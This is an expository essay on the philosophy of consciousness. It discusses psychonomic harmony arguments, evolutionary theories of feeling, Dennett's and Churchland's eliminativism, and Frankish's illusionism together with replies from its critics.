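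Cutter and Crummett accept the usual evolutionary account of why burns hurt, but they say it depends on a law connecting pain with avoidance, and that explaining this law is not a biologist's job. They explain it by appeal to God, who would have a reason to choose laws that make conscious lives go well. To illustrate, they suppose that this harmony between feelings and behavior is 50 times likelier if God exists than if God doesn't, and that someone starts out thinking atheism 10 times likelier than theism. On discovering the harmony, that person should think theism 5 times likelier than atheism.

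The calculation is correct, but the figure of 50 is an assumption that depends on how we spread our credence over all the laws we can imagine. Nobody knows whether those laws were ever real alternatives. Physicalists can add that God could not choose which feelings are identical to which brain states. Cutter and Crummett reply with a story about someone who visits an island, fairly sure that no human could move the boulders there, and finds them standing in a neat circle. The visitor should conclude that someone moved them. They argue that harmony is likewise evidence that the links between brain and feeling are open to choice. The comparison assumes that the links could look arranged, as the boulders do, but they will not look arranged to someone who thinks that pain consists partly in wanting it to stop.

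The philosopher Adam Pautz, who finds harmony deeply troubling, raises another difficulty. He asks why we should not infer a God who loves suffering, given how much of it there is. Cutter and Crummett answer that an all-knowing being would know what is worth doing and so would be motivated to do it. They admit that their evidence also fits other views on which the universe tends towards what is valuable.

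In *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, Bradford Saad (2022) argues that harmony supports panpsychism instead. A man's lottery win is less striking if many other people bought tickets and lost. Similarly, the harmony in our own lives is less striking if most conscious things are not living creatures and have experiences unrelated to what they do. Saad also objects to the idea of a designer who values harmony, because such a designer would have made surprisingly little use of the universe if only living things are conscious.

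One problem for Saad is that other people's tickets did not make Winslow more likely to win. Saad replies that we know this because we know how lotteries work, but we have no such knowledge about how we came to be the conscious beings we are. His reply makes the objection inconclusive, but it doesn't show that the existence of unharmonious minds would make our own harmony more likely. His argument also requires us to believe in a vast number of minds for which there is little other evidence.

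In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Joseph Schmid asks the more basic question of why the laws connecting matter and experience fit the actual universe well enough to produce any experience at all. Dualists could imagine laws that gave feelings only to physical states that never occur.

### Learning as a sign of consciousness

Biologists usually start from what conscious animals can do. In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), the neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka argue that the best sign of consciousness is what they call unlimited associative learning.

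Many simple animals can learn that one thing follows another. A sea slug, for example, can learn to withdraw from a touch that usually comes before a shock. An animal with unlimited associative learning can also learn about a new combination of features, such as a colour, shape and smell that mean danger only when they occur together. It can learn that one signal predicts another, connect events separated by a gap in time, and quickly revise whether it treats something as good or bad.

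A brain that learns like this has to combine features into a single object, hold the object in memory, evaluate it, make the result widely available within the brain, and distinguish the animal's own movements from changes in the world. Researchers often list the same abilities as marks of consciousness. Ginsburg and Jablonka conclude that an animal with unlimited associative learning has everything needed for a minimal form of consciousness. They think such animals first appeared during the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, and that their learning helped cause the rapid spread of new kinds of animal. Likely candidates today include most vertebrates, some arthropods such as bees, and octopuses and their relatives.

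In 1998 the neuroscientists Robert Clark and Larry Squire played volunteers a tone and then blew a puff of air into their eyes. When the tone continued until the puff arrived, people learned to blink at the tone whether or not they had noticed the connection. When a short silence separated the two, only those who had noticed the connection learned. But in 2009, researchers found that some patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state could learn across such a gap. Either this kind of learning does not require consciousness, or those patients were conscious despite the diagnosis, and we cannot tell from the learning test which is true.

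The theory explains why access consciousness would have evolved, because every ability on the list concerns the use of information. Whether it explains experience depends on whether there is more to experience than such abilities. Ginsburg and Jablonka compare their approach to research on the origin of life, in which scientists look for a capacity that only a complete living system would have. A follower of Chalmers would answer that a machine might learn in all these ways and feel nothing. The theory could still help to decide which animals are probably conscious, even if it doesn't explain why they are.

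### Weighing hunger against pain

Veit, who debated Goff about the blind neuroscientist, proposes a more direct function for feelings. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness* (2023), he argues that consciousness evolved to help animals make trade-offs. An animal has to divide its time and energy among feeding, escaping, growing and mating, and what helps with one often harms another. Hunger, heat and danger also have no common unit, but an animal can compare them if each feels good or bad to some degree.

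Veit uses the term "pathological complexity" for, roughly, how complicated an animal's trade-offs are. He thinks these trade-offs became much harder in the Cambrian, when animals with more complex and mobile bodies had many more ways to act. On his account, good and bad feelings came early in the evolution of consciousness, and richer perception and a sense of self could develop later. If he is right, we should expect James's match, because an animal that found burns delightful would make disastrous choices. His account would also explain why worse injuries hurt more, since an animal needs to know how much it should give up to avoid them.

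Some animals do trade off harm against reward. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, and the crabs were less likely to abandon a preferred type of shell. Lars Chittka's group in London let bumblebees choose between heated and unheated feeders. The bees mostly avoided the heated feeders when both kinds were equally sweet, but used them more often when the unheated ones held weaker sugar water. A simple reflex to heat would not depend on how sweet the alternative was.

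These results suggest that the animals' brains weigh different kinds of information together, but that need not involve feeling. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is more likely to cross a harmful barrier towards the smell of food when hungry. Either the worm has simple feelings, or a nervous system can make at least basic trade-offs without them. A programmer could also have a robot compare numerical scores for battery charge and damage, with no obvious need for pain.

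Veit can reply that the question is how animals do the weighing, not how a robot might. If pain is the state that does it in animals, selection favoured pain because it did the weighing. Similarly, hearts evolved because they pump blood, even though an engineer can build a pump from other materials. But this reply assumes that pain is the state that does the weighing. The behaviour of bees and crabs cannot establish that by itself, since an epiphenomenalist would predict the same behaviour.

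### Nagel's complaint about Darwin

Thomas Nagel thinks that gaps like this one reveal a fault in the standard scientific picture. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he argues that an account of how conscious animals evolved has to explain why they are conscious, as well as why they have the bodies and behaviour they do. The usual account starts with chemistry and proceeds by mutation and selection, so it is entirely physical. If physical facts cannot explain experience, that account is incomplete, however well it explains wings and eyes. Nagel also thinks that a satisfactory explanation should show why conscious creatures were reasonably likely to appear.

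He is an atheist and does not want to bring in a designer, so he suggests that there may be natural laws that tend towards life, mind and value. These would operate alongside the laws of physics and make some outcomes more likely because of what those outcomes lead to.

In a review, the philosopher Elliott Sober objected to Nagel's demand that an explanation show its result was likely, arguing that remarkable things can be improbable. A good historical explanation may show how something happened without showing that it was likely, and biologists do not consider their account of a species defective because the species might never have evolved. But Nagel's main argument doesn't depend on that demand. It depends only on the claim that physical facts cannot explain experience, which physicalists deny. The theory of how traits spread needs no addition if they are right, and even if they are wrong,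 the gap is in our understanding of matter and experience.

His positive proposal also faces the same difficulty as quantum versions of interactionism. A tendency towards life and mind would have to change the probabilities that physics gives, and physicists have found no sign of such a change.

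## Eliminativism: denying that there are qualia

Nagel's complaint and the hard problem both assume that there are felt qualities for a theory to explain. Eliminativists question such assumptions. An eliminativist about something thinks that it does not exist, or that we should stop using the concept. Eliminativists in the philosophy of mind reject different things. Paul Churchland doubts that there are beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett and Georges Rey deny that experiences have qualia. Kathleen Wilkes and Elizabeth Irvine doubt that "consciousness" is a useful word for scientists, and they could be right even if everyone is conscious.

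*Eliminativism about consciousness* (Irvine and Sprevak, 2018) distinguishes denying that a thing exists from wanting scientists to stop talking about it. The physicist Ernst Mach did not believe in atoms, but he thought physicists should go on talking about them because it helped them make predictions. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, by contrast, did not deny that inner mental states existed, but he considered them irrelevant to explaining behaviour.

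### Phlogiston, demons and water

Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off. When they learned that burning things combine with oxygen instead, they concluded that phlogiston did not exist. Chemists had also thought that water was an element, but when they learned that it is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, they did not conclude that water did not exist.

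The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* makes the same contrast between light and demons. Physicists greatly revised their ideas about light when they identified it with electromagnetic radiation, but they never said light was unreal. Doctors did abandon the idea of demons, because nothing in the modern account of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles an evil spirit.

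David Lewis's account of how words like "qualia" get their meaning suggests a test for whether qualia exist. We list what people believe about qualia, and if something fits the list closely enough, they exist. But it is hard to say what counts as close enough. Stephen Stich, who once supported eliminativism, came to think that nobody can give a principled answer.

Dennett argued in 1978 that our concept of pain requires that nobody can be mistaken about being in pain, and that pain is awful in itself. Yet some patients on morphine say they are in excruciating pain that is not unpleasant. Either they are mistaken about being in pain, or pain is not always awful, so Dennett concluded that nothing fits the concept. But one could equally say that pain exists and that people were wrong about one of its features, as they were about water.

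People could point to water before they had any theory of it, whereas phlogiston was a hypothesis. Pain seems more like water, which is a reason to keep believing in it. Still, people who pointed at supposed victims of demonic possession were pointing at real patients, but were wrong about what those patients had in common. An eliminativist can likewise accept that burns, tastes and colours are real examples of something, but deny that they share the special property philosophers attribute to them.

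### Beliefs and desires

Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that our everyday way of explaining one another's behavior is a theory, and quite probably a false one. We say that the person with the burnt hand put on a glove because they wanted to avoid another burn and believed a glove would protect them. Such explanations rely on rough laws, such as the law that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Churchland calls these laws together folk psychology. People feel certain that they can observe beliefs and desires in themselves, but he thinks this may be as mistaken as the ancient certainty that the sphere of the stars turns daily.

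Paul Churchland argues that folk psychology tells us almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how babies learn before they can speak. In his view it has hardly improved since Sophocles, and its categories match nothing in neuroscience. He concludes only that we should take seriously the possibility that neuroscientists will replace it, as chemists replaced alchemy.

Defenders of folk psychology reply that it predicts what people do very well. Functionalists add that a belief is whatever state plays a certain role, so discoveries about neurons could hardly show that there are no beliefs. Churchland answers that alchemists could have defended themselves in the same way. They thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shine and melt. Faced with modern chemistry, they could have said that "ensouled by mercury" just means being disposed to shine, to melt when heated, and so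 on. Many things would fit that definition, but alchemy would still be a terrible theory. Defining pain by its functional role risks the same problem, because a loose enough definition can save almost any concept.

Another common objection is that eliminativism refutes itself, since nobody can sincerely assert that there are no beliefs without believing it. Churchland compares this to a seventeenth-century argument that anyone who denies that vital spirit exists must be dead, and so cannot be saying anything meaningful. The comparison shows that the objection assumes the theory in dispute. Eliminativists still have the large task of explaining what asserting something is, if not expressing a belief.

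Churchland thought feelings had by then become less of an obstacle to materialism than beliefs. Dennett held almost the opposite view. He accepted talk of beliefs as a legitimate way to describe people and predict their behavior, but he rejected qualia.

### What Dennett denies

The verb "to quine" comes from a joke dictionary, which defines it as denying resolutely the existence or importance of something real or significant. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, uses the word ironically, but he means the denial seriously. He accepts that people have conscious experiences and that these experiences have properties. He denies that any of the properties are special in the ways that philosophers have claimed. Traditionally, qualia have four features:

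- **Ineffable:** nobody can put into words exactly how coffee tastes to them.
- **Intrinsic:** the taste belongs to the experience itself, and does not depend on its relations to anything else, such as whether the person likes it.
- **Private:** nobody else can observe the taste or compare it with their own.
- **Directly apprehended:** a person knows the taste just by having it, without needing evidence.

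Dennett illustrates the idea he is attacking by imagining a machine that analyses wine and prints comments such as "a flamboyant and velvety Pinot". The machine might be more accurate and consistent than human tasters, but most people feel that it would lack something they have when they taste wine. Dennett says that anyone who shares this feeling believes in qualia in the sense he means.

### Chase and Sanborn

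Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn are coffee tasters at Maxwell House, where their job is to make sure that the coffee always tastes the same. Both loved it when they started, but about six years later neither likes it. Chase says that the coffee tastes just as it always did, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says that his standards haven't changed. He thinks that something has gone wrong with his taste buds, or another part of his perceptual machinery, so the coffee no longer tastes to him as it did. The other tasters agree that the coffee has not changed.

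Either man could be wrong. The coffee's taste may have shifted for Chase so gradually that he never noticed, in which case he is in the position Sanborn describes. Nostalgia may have distorted Sanborn's memory of the coffee, much as adults who return to their old classroom often find the desks much smaller than they remember. Or both men may have changed a little in each way.

Dennett thinks that tests would help only in extreme cases. If Chase cannot recognise the same coffee twice in a blind tasting, minutes apart, we should not trust his comparison across six years. If doctors found a fault in the pathways from Sanborn's tongue, his story would be more plausible. But Chase's words and actions depend both on how the coffee tastes to him and on how he reacts to the taste, and we can observe only the combined result.

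Dennett argues that even complete knowledge of the brain would not settle how something tastes to a person. Suppose surgeons rewire Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty, and he gradually adapts until he calls sugar sweet again and passes every test. Physiologists discover that the adaptation took place in the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. If Chase's experience occurs before this comparison, sugar still tastes salty to him, and his memories have changed to match. If it occurs afterwards, sugar tastes sweet again. The physiologists can describe every step between tongue and speech without knowing at which step the experience occurs. Asking Chase would not help, because he cannot tell the two cases apart, and his opinion is what they wanted to check.

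Chase might avoid the problem by saying that the coffee must taste different now because he dislikes it. Beer drinkers sometimes talk this way. They say that nobody could like the taste of their first sip, and that people who come to enjoy beer are enjoying a different taste. But if liking something is part of how it tastes, the taste is not intrinsic. If Chase instead treats the taste as separate from his reaction, he loses his direct knowledge of whether it has changed. Dennett thinks that people have never decided whether "the taste" includes their reaction, and that the concept is therefore confused.

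Dennett also thinks that some questions about experience have no answer. People who wear spectacles that turn everything upside down adapt within days. We could ask whether their visual field has turned the right way up again or whether the rest of their mind has adjusted to an upside-down one. Dennett thinks it is naive to insist that one of these must be true, and he takes the same view of Chase's coffee.

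### Why experience seems indescribable

Dennett replaces the four features with more modest ones. Experiences are hard to describe, he says, because our senses respond to very complex patterns. He compares this to a box that spies tear in two so that each can recognise the other. No one could practically describe the jagged edge well enough for it to be copied, but the other half fits it exactly. Similarly, someone who hears an osprey for the first time learns to recognise a sound that the bird book could not fully convey.

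Training can make an experience easier to describe. The sound of a guitar's lowest string may seem simple and impossible to analyse. But if a player plucks the string while touching it lightly at the octave, a higher note sounds, and listeners can then hear that note as part of the sound of the open string. The sound that seemed simple had parts all along, which is good evidence that people can mistake a limit of their descriptions for a property of the experience. It does not show that every felt quality has parts.

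### Can there be a fact that nobody could discover?

Realists about qualia can reply that there may be a fact even if nobody can discover it. Nobody will ever know how many leaves a certain oak had on a certain day in the year 1000, but it had some number. Likewise, perhaps the coffee tastes to Chase as it did six years ago, or perhaps it does not, and we cannot find out which. Dennett's argument would be quick if undetectable differences were never real, but philosophers now widely question that principle.

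Dennett has a better answer, which is that defenders of qualia claimed people know their own qualia more intimately than they know anything else, while nobody claimed direct knowledge of the leaves. Yet Chase would have to consult experts to find out whether the taste had changed for him, and they might not be able to help. Realists can maintain that there is a fact about whether the taste has changed only if they admit that people may lack direct knowledge of it.

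Defenders of qualia may still insist that people know what their experience is like at the moment. Dennett asks what follows from this supposed knowledge if it cannot tell us anything about Chase or Sanborn. He cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who says he knows how tall he is and proves it by laying his hand on top of his head. But something does seem to follow, because, as Irvine and Sprevak point out, someone looking at green grass, grey rock and blue sky can tell that the colours look different from one another without comparing them to anything in the past. So memory problems, which affect most of Dennett's examples, do not show that people know nothing about their own qualia.

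Many realists also deny that they ever believed in all four features. They say only that there is something it is like to have an experience. Frankish calls these minimal qualia "diet qualia" and the traditional kind "classic qualia". To argue against diet qualia, Irvine and Sprevak imagine Lara, who wakes up after secret brain surgery to find that blue things look yellow. Like Chase, she cannot tell whether her experiences or her memories have changed, and brain scans do not help unless she knows where in the chain of events the experience occurs. Irvine and Sprevak argue that if qualia make no detectable difference, we have no good reason to believe in them. They concede that the green, grey and blue landscape is a problem for this argument too.

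Physicalist realists can also reply that if an experience is a brain process, a well-supported theory could tell us which one. Global workspace theorists, for instance, would look for the taste at the stage where information about it becomes widely available, and finding that stage would settle whether the taste occurs before or after the comparison with memory. Dennett allows that scientists might find a use for the word "qualia" in this way, but he thinks they would then be talking about something else, because Chase would have no special knowledge of it. A realist who never demanded such knowledge can accept the result. The remaining dispute is partly about how much of the traditional description a property has to fit to count as a quale.

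Some critics think that eliminativists deny the obvious, and the philosopher Galen Strawson wrote that they "seem to be out of their minds". The charge is unfair if it means that Dennett thinks nobody tastes coffee or suffers from burns. According to PhilPapers' *Eliminativism about qualia*, people who reject qualia typically accept that there is conscious experience, such as colour perception. But a follower of Chalmers will say that a state without any felt quality is not really an experience.

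### Reports and missed changes

Dennett called his method for studying consciousness heterophenomenology, meaning the study of another person's experience from the outside. The investigator records what people say about their experience and treats it as an account of how things seem to them, without assuming that it is true. Dennett compared this to fiction, where Dostoevsky can't be wrong that the hero of *Crime and Punishment* has light brown hair. People have similar authority over how things seem to them, but not over what is happening inside them. The investigator then tries to explain why they say what they do.

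Most psychologists already do something close to this, and a realist can use the method too. Dennett thinks a complete explanation of what people say and believe about their experiences would leave nothing out, but realists such as Chalmers think it would leave out the experiences themselves.

Change blindness gives one reason not to take people's reports of their experience at face value. In a typical experiment, a photograph alternates with an altered copy, separated by a brief blank screen. Viewers often take many seconds to spot a large change, such as an object that keeps vanishing, though it is obvious once they have seen it. Most people expect to notice such changes at once, so they overestimate how much of a scene they take in.

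Dennett used the effect in 2005 to argue against qualia. He asked whether a viewer's colour qualia are changing when a patch of the picture changes colour every second and the viewer has not noticed. If they are, people can fail to notice changes in their own qualia. If they are not, qualia depend on what people notice and judge, and so are not intrinsic. Anyone who answers "I don't know" has admitted that they need outside help to find out about their own experience. This is Chase's predicament again, but an experimenter can produce it in a laboratory.

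The experiments are good evidence that people misjudge how detailed their experience is and how well they would notice changes, but weaker evidence against experience itself. Perhaps viewers see both colours vividly but the blank screen stops them from comparing the two. Or perhaps they experience little outside the part they are attending to. Both explanations allow for felt qualities, and we cannot tell from the experiments alone which is right.

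### Rey's computer

Georges Rey reached a conclusion similar to Dennett's by considering theories of consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in the 1980s that we can easily imagine a computer with the abilities these theories propose, such as monitoring its own internal states or representing its own thoughts. Yet most people would not consider such a computer conscious. Chalmers would conclude that the theories leave something out. Rey suggests that the missing "inner light" may not exist in people either, and may only be a relic of Descartes's picture of the mind.

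Chalmers and Rey both assume that such a computer would lack what we ordinarily mean by consciousness, but they draw opposite conclusions. Someone who thinks that the computer would be conscious can reject both conclusions. Rey also needs to explain why people are so sure that they have the inner light. Frankish thinks that introspection creates an illusion, and he finds the label "eliminativism" misleading partly because it suggests a mere error of theory. *Eliminativism about Phenomenology* (2024) defends the view that belief in phenomenal properties is an error of theory, which people make when they reflect on what they find by introspection. If this is right, people who have never done any philosophy may not believe in phenomenal properties.

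### The word "consciousness"

Some evidence from other languages seems to support that idea. Wilkes argued in 1988 that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and English before the seventeenth century have no equivalent of "phenomenal consciousness". In *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?*, Bayne (2026) reports her argument and adds an example from Chile, where Mapudungun speakers use the word *rakizuam* to talk about the mind. The word covers some of what English speakers mean by "consciousness", but also includes awareness of depending on other people and nature.

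As Bayne admits, the lack of a word settles little, since these languages had no word for quarks either. But it does count against the assumption that everyone finds consciousness puzzling in the way Western philosophers do. Irvine (2019) argues in *Explaining variation within the meta-problem* that we should take seriously the possibility that some people lack the intuitions behind the hard problem, though she says there is very little evidence either way. A realist might answer that people can have experiences without forming a general concept of them.

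Bayne, a philosopher who works on consciousness, asks whether the word "consciousness" picks out one natural kind, a group of things that share an underlying nature. Gold is a natural kind because every sample consists of the same element. The word "consciousness" may group things that do not belong together, or separate things that do. Bayne leaves the question open.

Irvine argues for dropping the word "consciousness" because of problems with how scientists measure it. In some experiments, people see a shape very briefly and must choose between two answers, such as square or circle. The results are stable, but they often imply that people saw things they insist they did not see. Other researchers ask people to describe what they saw or rate their confidence. That is closer to what most people mean by being conscious of something, but the answers vary with how researchers ask. The choice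 of measure also affects where in the brain researchers find consciousness. Some measures point to early sensory activity, and others to later activity connected with attention. According to Irvine, nobody has a neutral way to choose between the measures, so scientists should drop the general word and say exactly what they tested.

Her critics can say this is premature. Scientists often start with conflicting measures and improve them as their theories get better, and many would rather refine a rough concept than abandon it. Psychologists still use the concept of memory, for example, though it includes several quite different abilities.

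Even if Irvine is right, her conclusion is much weaker than the claim that nobody has experiences. Botanists have no use for the category of weeds, which covers many unrelated plants that people don't want, but gardens still contain weeds. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that proposals like hers should not count as eliminativism at all. Irvine also doubts that there is a genuine hard problem, but this does not follow from the difficulty of measuring consciousness. If scientists gave up the concept of consciousness and studied pain, colour vision and wakefulness separately, Chalmers could still ask why the brain processes involved in pain hurt.

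## Illusionism: what it claims and what it denies

Illusionists hold that Chalmers's question has no answer, because the brain processes involved in pain do not have the felt quality he wants explained. They think we should ask instead why people are so sure that there is such a quality. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), Keith Frankish named the view and argued that it deserves a research programme, but he did not offer a finished theory.

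### Psychokinesis

Suppose a performer seems to move objects by thought alone, an ability called psychokinesis. Current science doesn't explain how anyone could do this. Frankish describes three ways to respond. We could accept that the performer has the power and revise physics to include psychic forces. We could accept the power but argue that it works through forces we already know, such as electromagnetism. Or we could conclude that it is a trick and try to find out how the performer does it.

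Frankish sorts theories of consciousness into three groups. Radical realists think phenomenal properties are real and that present-day science cannot explain them. This group includes dualists, people who look to new physics, and "mysterians", who suspect that the human mind cannot solve the problem. Conservative realists, who include most physicalists, think phenomenal properties are real and that ordinary science can explain them. Illusionists agree with radical realists that phenomenal properties seem too strange to be physical, and with conservative realists that physics needs no revision. They can hold both views because they think no experience has phenomenal properties.

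The magician James Randi, who exposed psychics, joked that if Uri Geller really was performing his feats by divine means, he was "doing it the hard way". Frankish applies the joke to nature, which he thinks would also have done things the hard way if it had given our experiences real phenomenal properties instead of just making us think they had them.

The comparison makes illusionism look more plausible than it is, since few scientists believe in psychokinesis and almost everyone believes in pain. It shows only that there is a third option, which people easily overlook in the case of consciousness.

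### Quasi-phenomenal properties

When the person who grabbed the hot pan attends to the pain, they are using introspection, the ability to notice one's own mental states. According to Frankish, introspection detects a real brain state that carries information about where the damage is and how bad it is, seizes attention, spoils the person's mood and makes them want the pain to stop. But introspection leaves out nearly all of this detail and represents the state as having one simple quality, the sting.

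Frankish uses the term "quasi-phenomenal property" for a physical property that introspection typically misrepresents as a phenomenal one. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever physical property typically makes introspection represent phenomenal redness. Merely having such a property doesn't feel like anything, so the property raises no hard problem.

The psychologist Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that, from one angle, looks like a Penrose triangle, a solid figure that cannot exist. In *Not Disillusioned*, a reply to his critics, Frankish (2016) points out that the best way to tell whether an object is of this kind is to see whether it creates the illusion. Such objects exist and can mislead us, but none of them is a Penrose triangle. In the same way, the brain states that strike us as red may have little in common except that they strike us that way.

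Many physicalists think that introspection misleads us about pain, for example by making it seem private or non-physical, but that pain does have a felt quality, which is physical. Frankish calls this weak illusionism and says one could equally call it weak realism. Papineau is a weak illusionist in this sense. Strong illusionists like Frankish hold that experiences have only quasi-phenomenal properties. If that is right, he argues, it would be misleading to call phenomenal properties real, just as it would be misleading to say that people have psychokinetic powers if they only seem to have them.

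### Pains, sights and King Lear

Galen Strawson and others accuse illusionists of denying that anyone is conscious. In *Illusionism and Its Place in Contemporary Philosophy of Mind*, an interview with Sklutová (2022), Frankish replied that our lives are full of conscious experiences, such as seeing, tasting and being in pain, and that it is natural to talk about how they feel. But he rejects the theory that these experiences involve direct awareness of private mental qualities.

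Frankish thinks the theory that colours are qualities in the mind is so familiar that people do not notice it is a theory. Children start out believing that the blue belongs to the sky. Later they learn that people see colours in dreams, when nothing of that colour is there, and that physicists find only light and surfaces. So they conclude that the blue must be in the mind. Frankish considers this conclusion natural but not the only possible one, since the quality may not exist anywhere.

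This is partly why Frankish avoids the word "eliminativism". It suggests that he rejects everyday psychology as a whole, as Paul Churchland did, and that he thinks talk of feelings has no use, but he holds neither view. To show how such talk could be useful without being literally true, he imagines Lucy, who has been to see *King Lear* and says that Lear's anguish was heartbreaking. There was no real anguish on the stage, and the actor's words and gestures were not heartbreaking in themselves. Lucy is responding to a fictional agony, and she is not making a mistake. Frankish thinks we can understand everyday talk about the taste of coffee in the same way, except that most people are like theatregoers who believe the play is real.

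The analogy is harder to accept for pain, because nobody feels Lear's agony. An illusionist can answer that the person with the burnt hand really is distressed and wants the pain to stop, and that only the simple inner quality is a fiction. Some critics still worry that illusionism removes whatever makes suffering matter. Frankish (2024) replies in *Neuroethics* that such objections beg the question. They do seem to assume that suffering matters because of its phenomenal properties, and an illusionist can say that it matters for other reasons.

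### So are we zombies?

If a zombie is simply a physical duplicate of a person that lacks phenomenal consciousness, illusionists have to say that we are all zombies. Frankish accepts this as a technical point. But philosophers usually add that zombies have no inner life, or, as Chalmers put it, that "all is dark inside". Frankish denies that this describes us. He thinks having an inner life consists in being aware of one's own sensory states in a way that creates the illusion of phenomenal properties. A zombie's brain works exactly as ours does, so on his view it would have an inner life too.

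His answer depends on separating two meanings of the claim that there is something it is like to see red. It may mean that the experience has a phenomenal property, which illusionists deny. Or it may mean that the person is aware of the experience because the brain represents it, much as the brain represents a tomato. In this second, functional sense, there is something it is like to be us and something it is like to be a zombie.

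Many people will feel they can imagine a creature whose brain represents it as having feelings but which has no inner life. Frankish answers that the illusion involves much more than a false belief, because it depends on a great many sensory states, each of which triggers thoughts, desires and emotions. He says that if we understood all of this, we could no longer clearly imagine a creature that had it but lacked an inner life. Dennett gave the same kind of reply about zombies, and Frankish admits that illusionists have yet to substantiate it.

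In *Illusionism's discontent*, the philosopher Katalin Balog suspects that such passages covertly reintroduce real feelings. She also objects that if being functionally aware of experiences is enough for there to be something it is like to have them, then Frankish has given a physicalist account of consciousness rather than denied it. Frankish replies that he is not analysing what people now mean by "what it is like". He expects people to come to think of their inner lives in the functional way as they learn more about introspection. Similarly, someone who learns how a magician does a trick sees the performance differently but does not conclude that the magic was real.

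### What is left after privacy?

Frankish argues that conservative realism is unstable. His argument runs roughly:

1. If phenomenal properties are physical, they are not private, intrinsic or ineffable, though they may seem to be.
2. If they are also real, they must be more than quasi-phenomenal. They must have some genuinely felt aspect, besides making us think that they do.
3. Once we take away privacy, intrinsicness and ineffability, there is no such aspect left.
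4. So a physicalist who believes in phenomenal properties is really an illusionist.

Most physicalists accept the first premise, or something close to it. The dispute is mainly about the third, which Frankish had been defending for years. In *Qualia*, a guest blog post, Frankish (2007) distinguished zero qualia, which he later called quasi-phenomenal properties, from classic and diet qualia, and said that he did not understand what diet qualia were. In *Quining diet qualia*, Frankish (2012) developed this into the claim that the diet notion has no distinctive content.

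Frankish also points to some existing physicalist theories, which say that an experience has a felt quality if the brain can represent it to itself. He thinks this sounds plausible only because anyone whose brain worked that way would be inclined to say that their experiences had a felt quality. If so, these theories explain why people believe in the quality, which is what an illusionist wants to explain.

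Schwitzgebel (2016), a realist, defines phenomenal consciousness by example in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*. It is the most obvious feature that sensory experiences, vivid emotions and dreams share and that his negative examples lack. The definition does not mention privacy or anything else that a physicalist would reject. Frankish accepts it, but says that the obvious feature might turn out to be that these states create the illusion of phenomenal properties. So he thinks the definition describes what everyone is trying to explain without saying anything that an illusionist has to deny.

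The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that we learn words like "pain" by pointing to examples, so if the examples have something physical in common, the words refer to that, and illusionism collapses into realism. Frankish replies that we may learn a word from examples and still come to associate it with a description, and that if the description is badly wrong, it is misleading to go on using the word. The dispute is over whether "pain" is like "water", a word we kept when our theory of water changed, or like "phlogiston", a word we dropped.

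Balog defends a version of the phenomenal concept strategy close to Papineau's, and concludes that a physicalist can believe in the quality of pain without being able to describe it in other terms. Frankish objects that the strategy explains at most why pain seems non-physical, not how it could be physical.

Balog has a fair point that being unable to define something does not show that it is unreal. But the demand for a definition puts more pressure on physicalists than on dualists. A dualist can say that the felt quality is basic and that there is nothing more to say about it, while a physicalist holds that it consists of something else. Frankish concedes that physicalists can resist the demand if they accept an explanatory gap, and suggests that others may prefer "an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality".

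Some philosophers accept the instability argument but draw other conclusions from it. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, compares conservative realists to people trying to show that our ideas of a square and a circle are ideas of the same thing. Yet he rejects physicalism and remains an illusionist. He worries that people worked out the physical picture of the world from their experience, so if experience is an illusion, they have less reason to trust that picture. Frankish answers that only the phenomenal aspect is illusory. Someone can correctly believe that there is a red postbox in front of them even if they are wrong that their experience has a reddish quality. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, goes further than Frankish does in that paper and argues that belief in phenomenal consciousness is incoherent in each of the four forms he examines.

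### The argument from anomaly

Frankish has another argument, which works against dualists as well as physicalists:

1. If a property resists physical explanation, or we can detect it only from a certain point of view, the simplest explanation is that it is illusory.
2. Phenomenal properties resist physical explanation, and each of us can detect only our own.
3. We could be mistaken in thinking that we have them.
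4. So they are probably illusory.

The explanatory gap, zombies and Mary's room all suggest that phenomenal properties do not fit into the physical world. Dualists cite them as evidence, but Frankish says they support illusionism at least as well. He defends the third premise by arguing that people can think or talk about their feelings only if the brain represents them, and that these representations can be wrong. We cannot check them by introspection, and neuroscientists find nothing like the sting of a burn when they examine the brain. Many critics reject this premise because they think nobody could be wrong about having an experience.

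The first premise has exceptions. In 1896 the physicist Henri Becquerel found that uranium salts darkened a photographic plate without any obvious source of energy. A few years later, Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde measured the heat given off by radium and found that it could melt more than its own weight of ice every hour. No known process could account for this, and some physicists wondered whether energy was conserved. But radioactivity was real, and physicists had to revise their theories to explain how the energy came from inside the atom.

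While physicists were puzzling over radium, the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered N-rays, which were supposed to make a faint light look slightly brighter. Dozens of others reported seeing the effect, but many physicists saw nothing. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism essential to the experiment. The observers went on reporting the same results.

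Radioactivity and N-rays both defied explanation, so that alone could not show which one was an illusion. The question was settled because different instruments detected radioactivity no matter who used them, whereas detecting N-rays depended on who was looking. By this test, phenomenal properties do look more like N-rays. But N-rays were supposed to be out in the laboratory, where other people should have been able to detect them. If the sting of a burn is private, a realist would not expect anyone else to find it, so their failure to find it is weak evidence against it.

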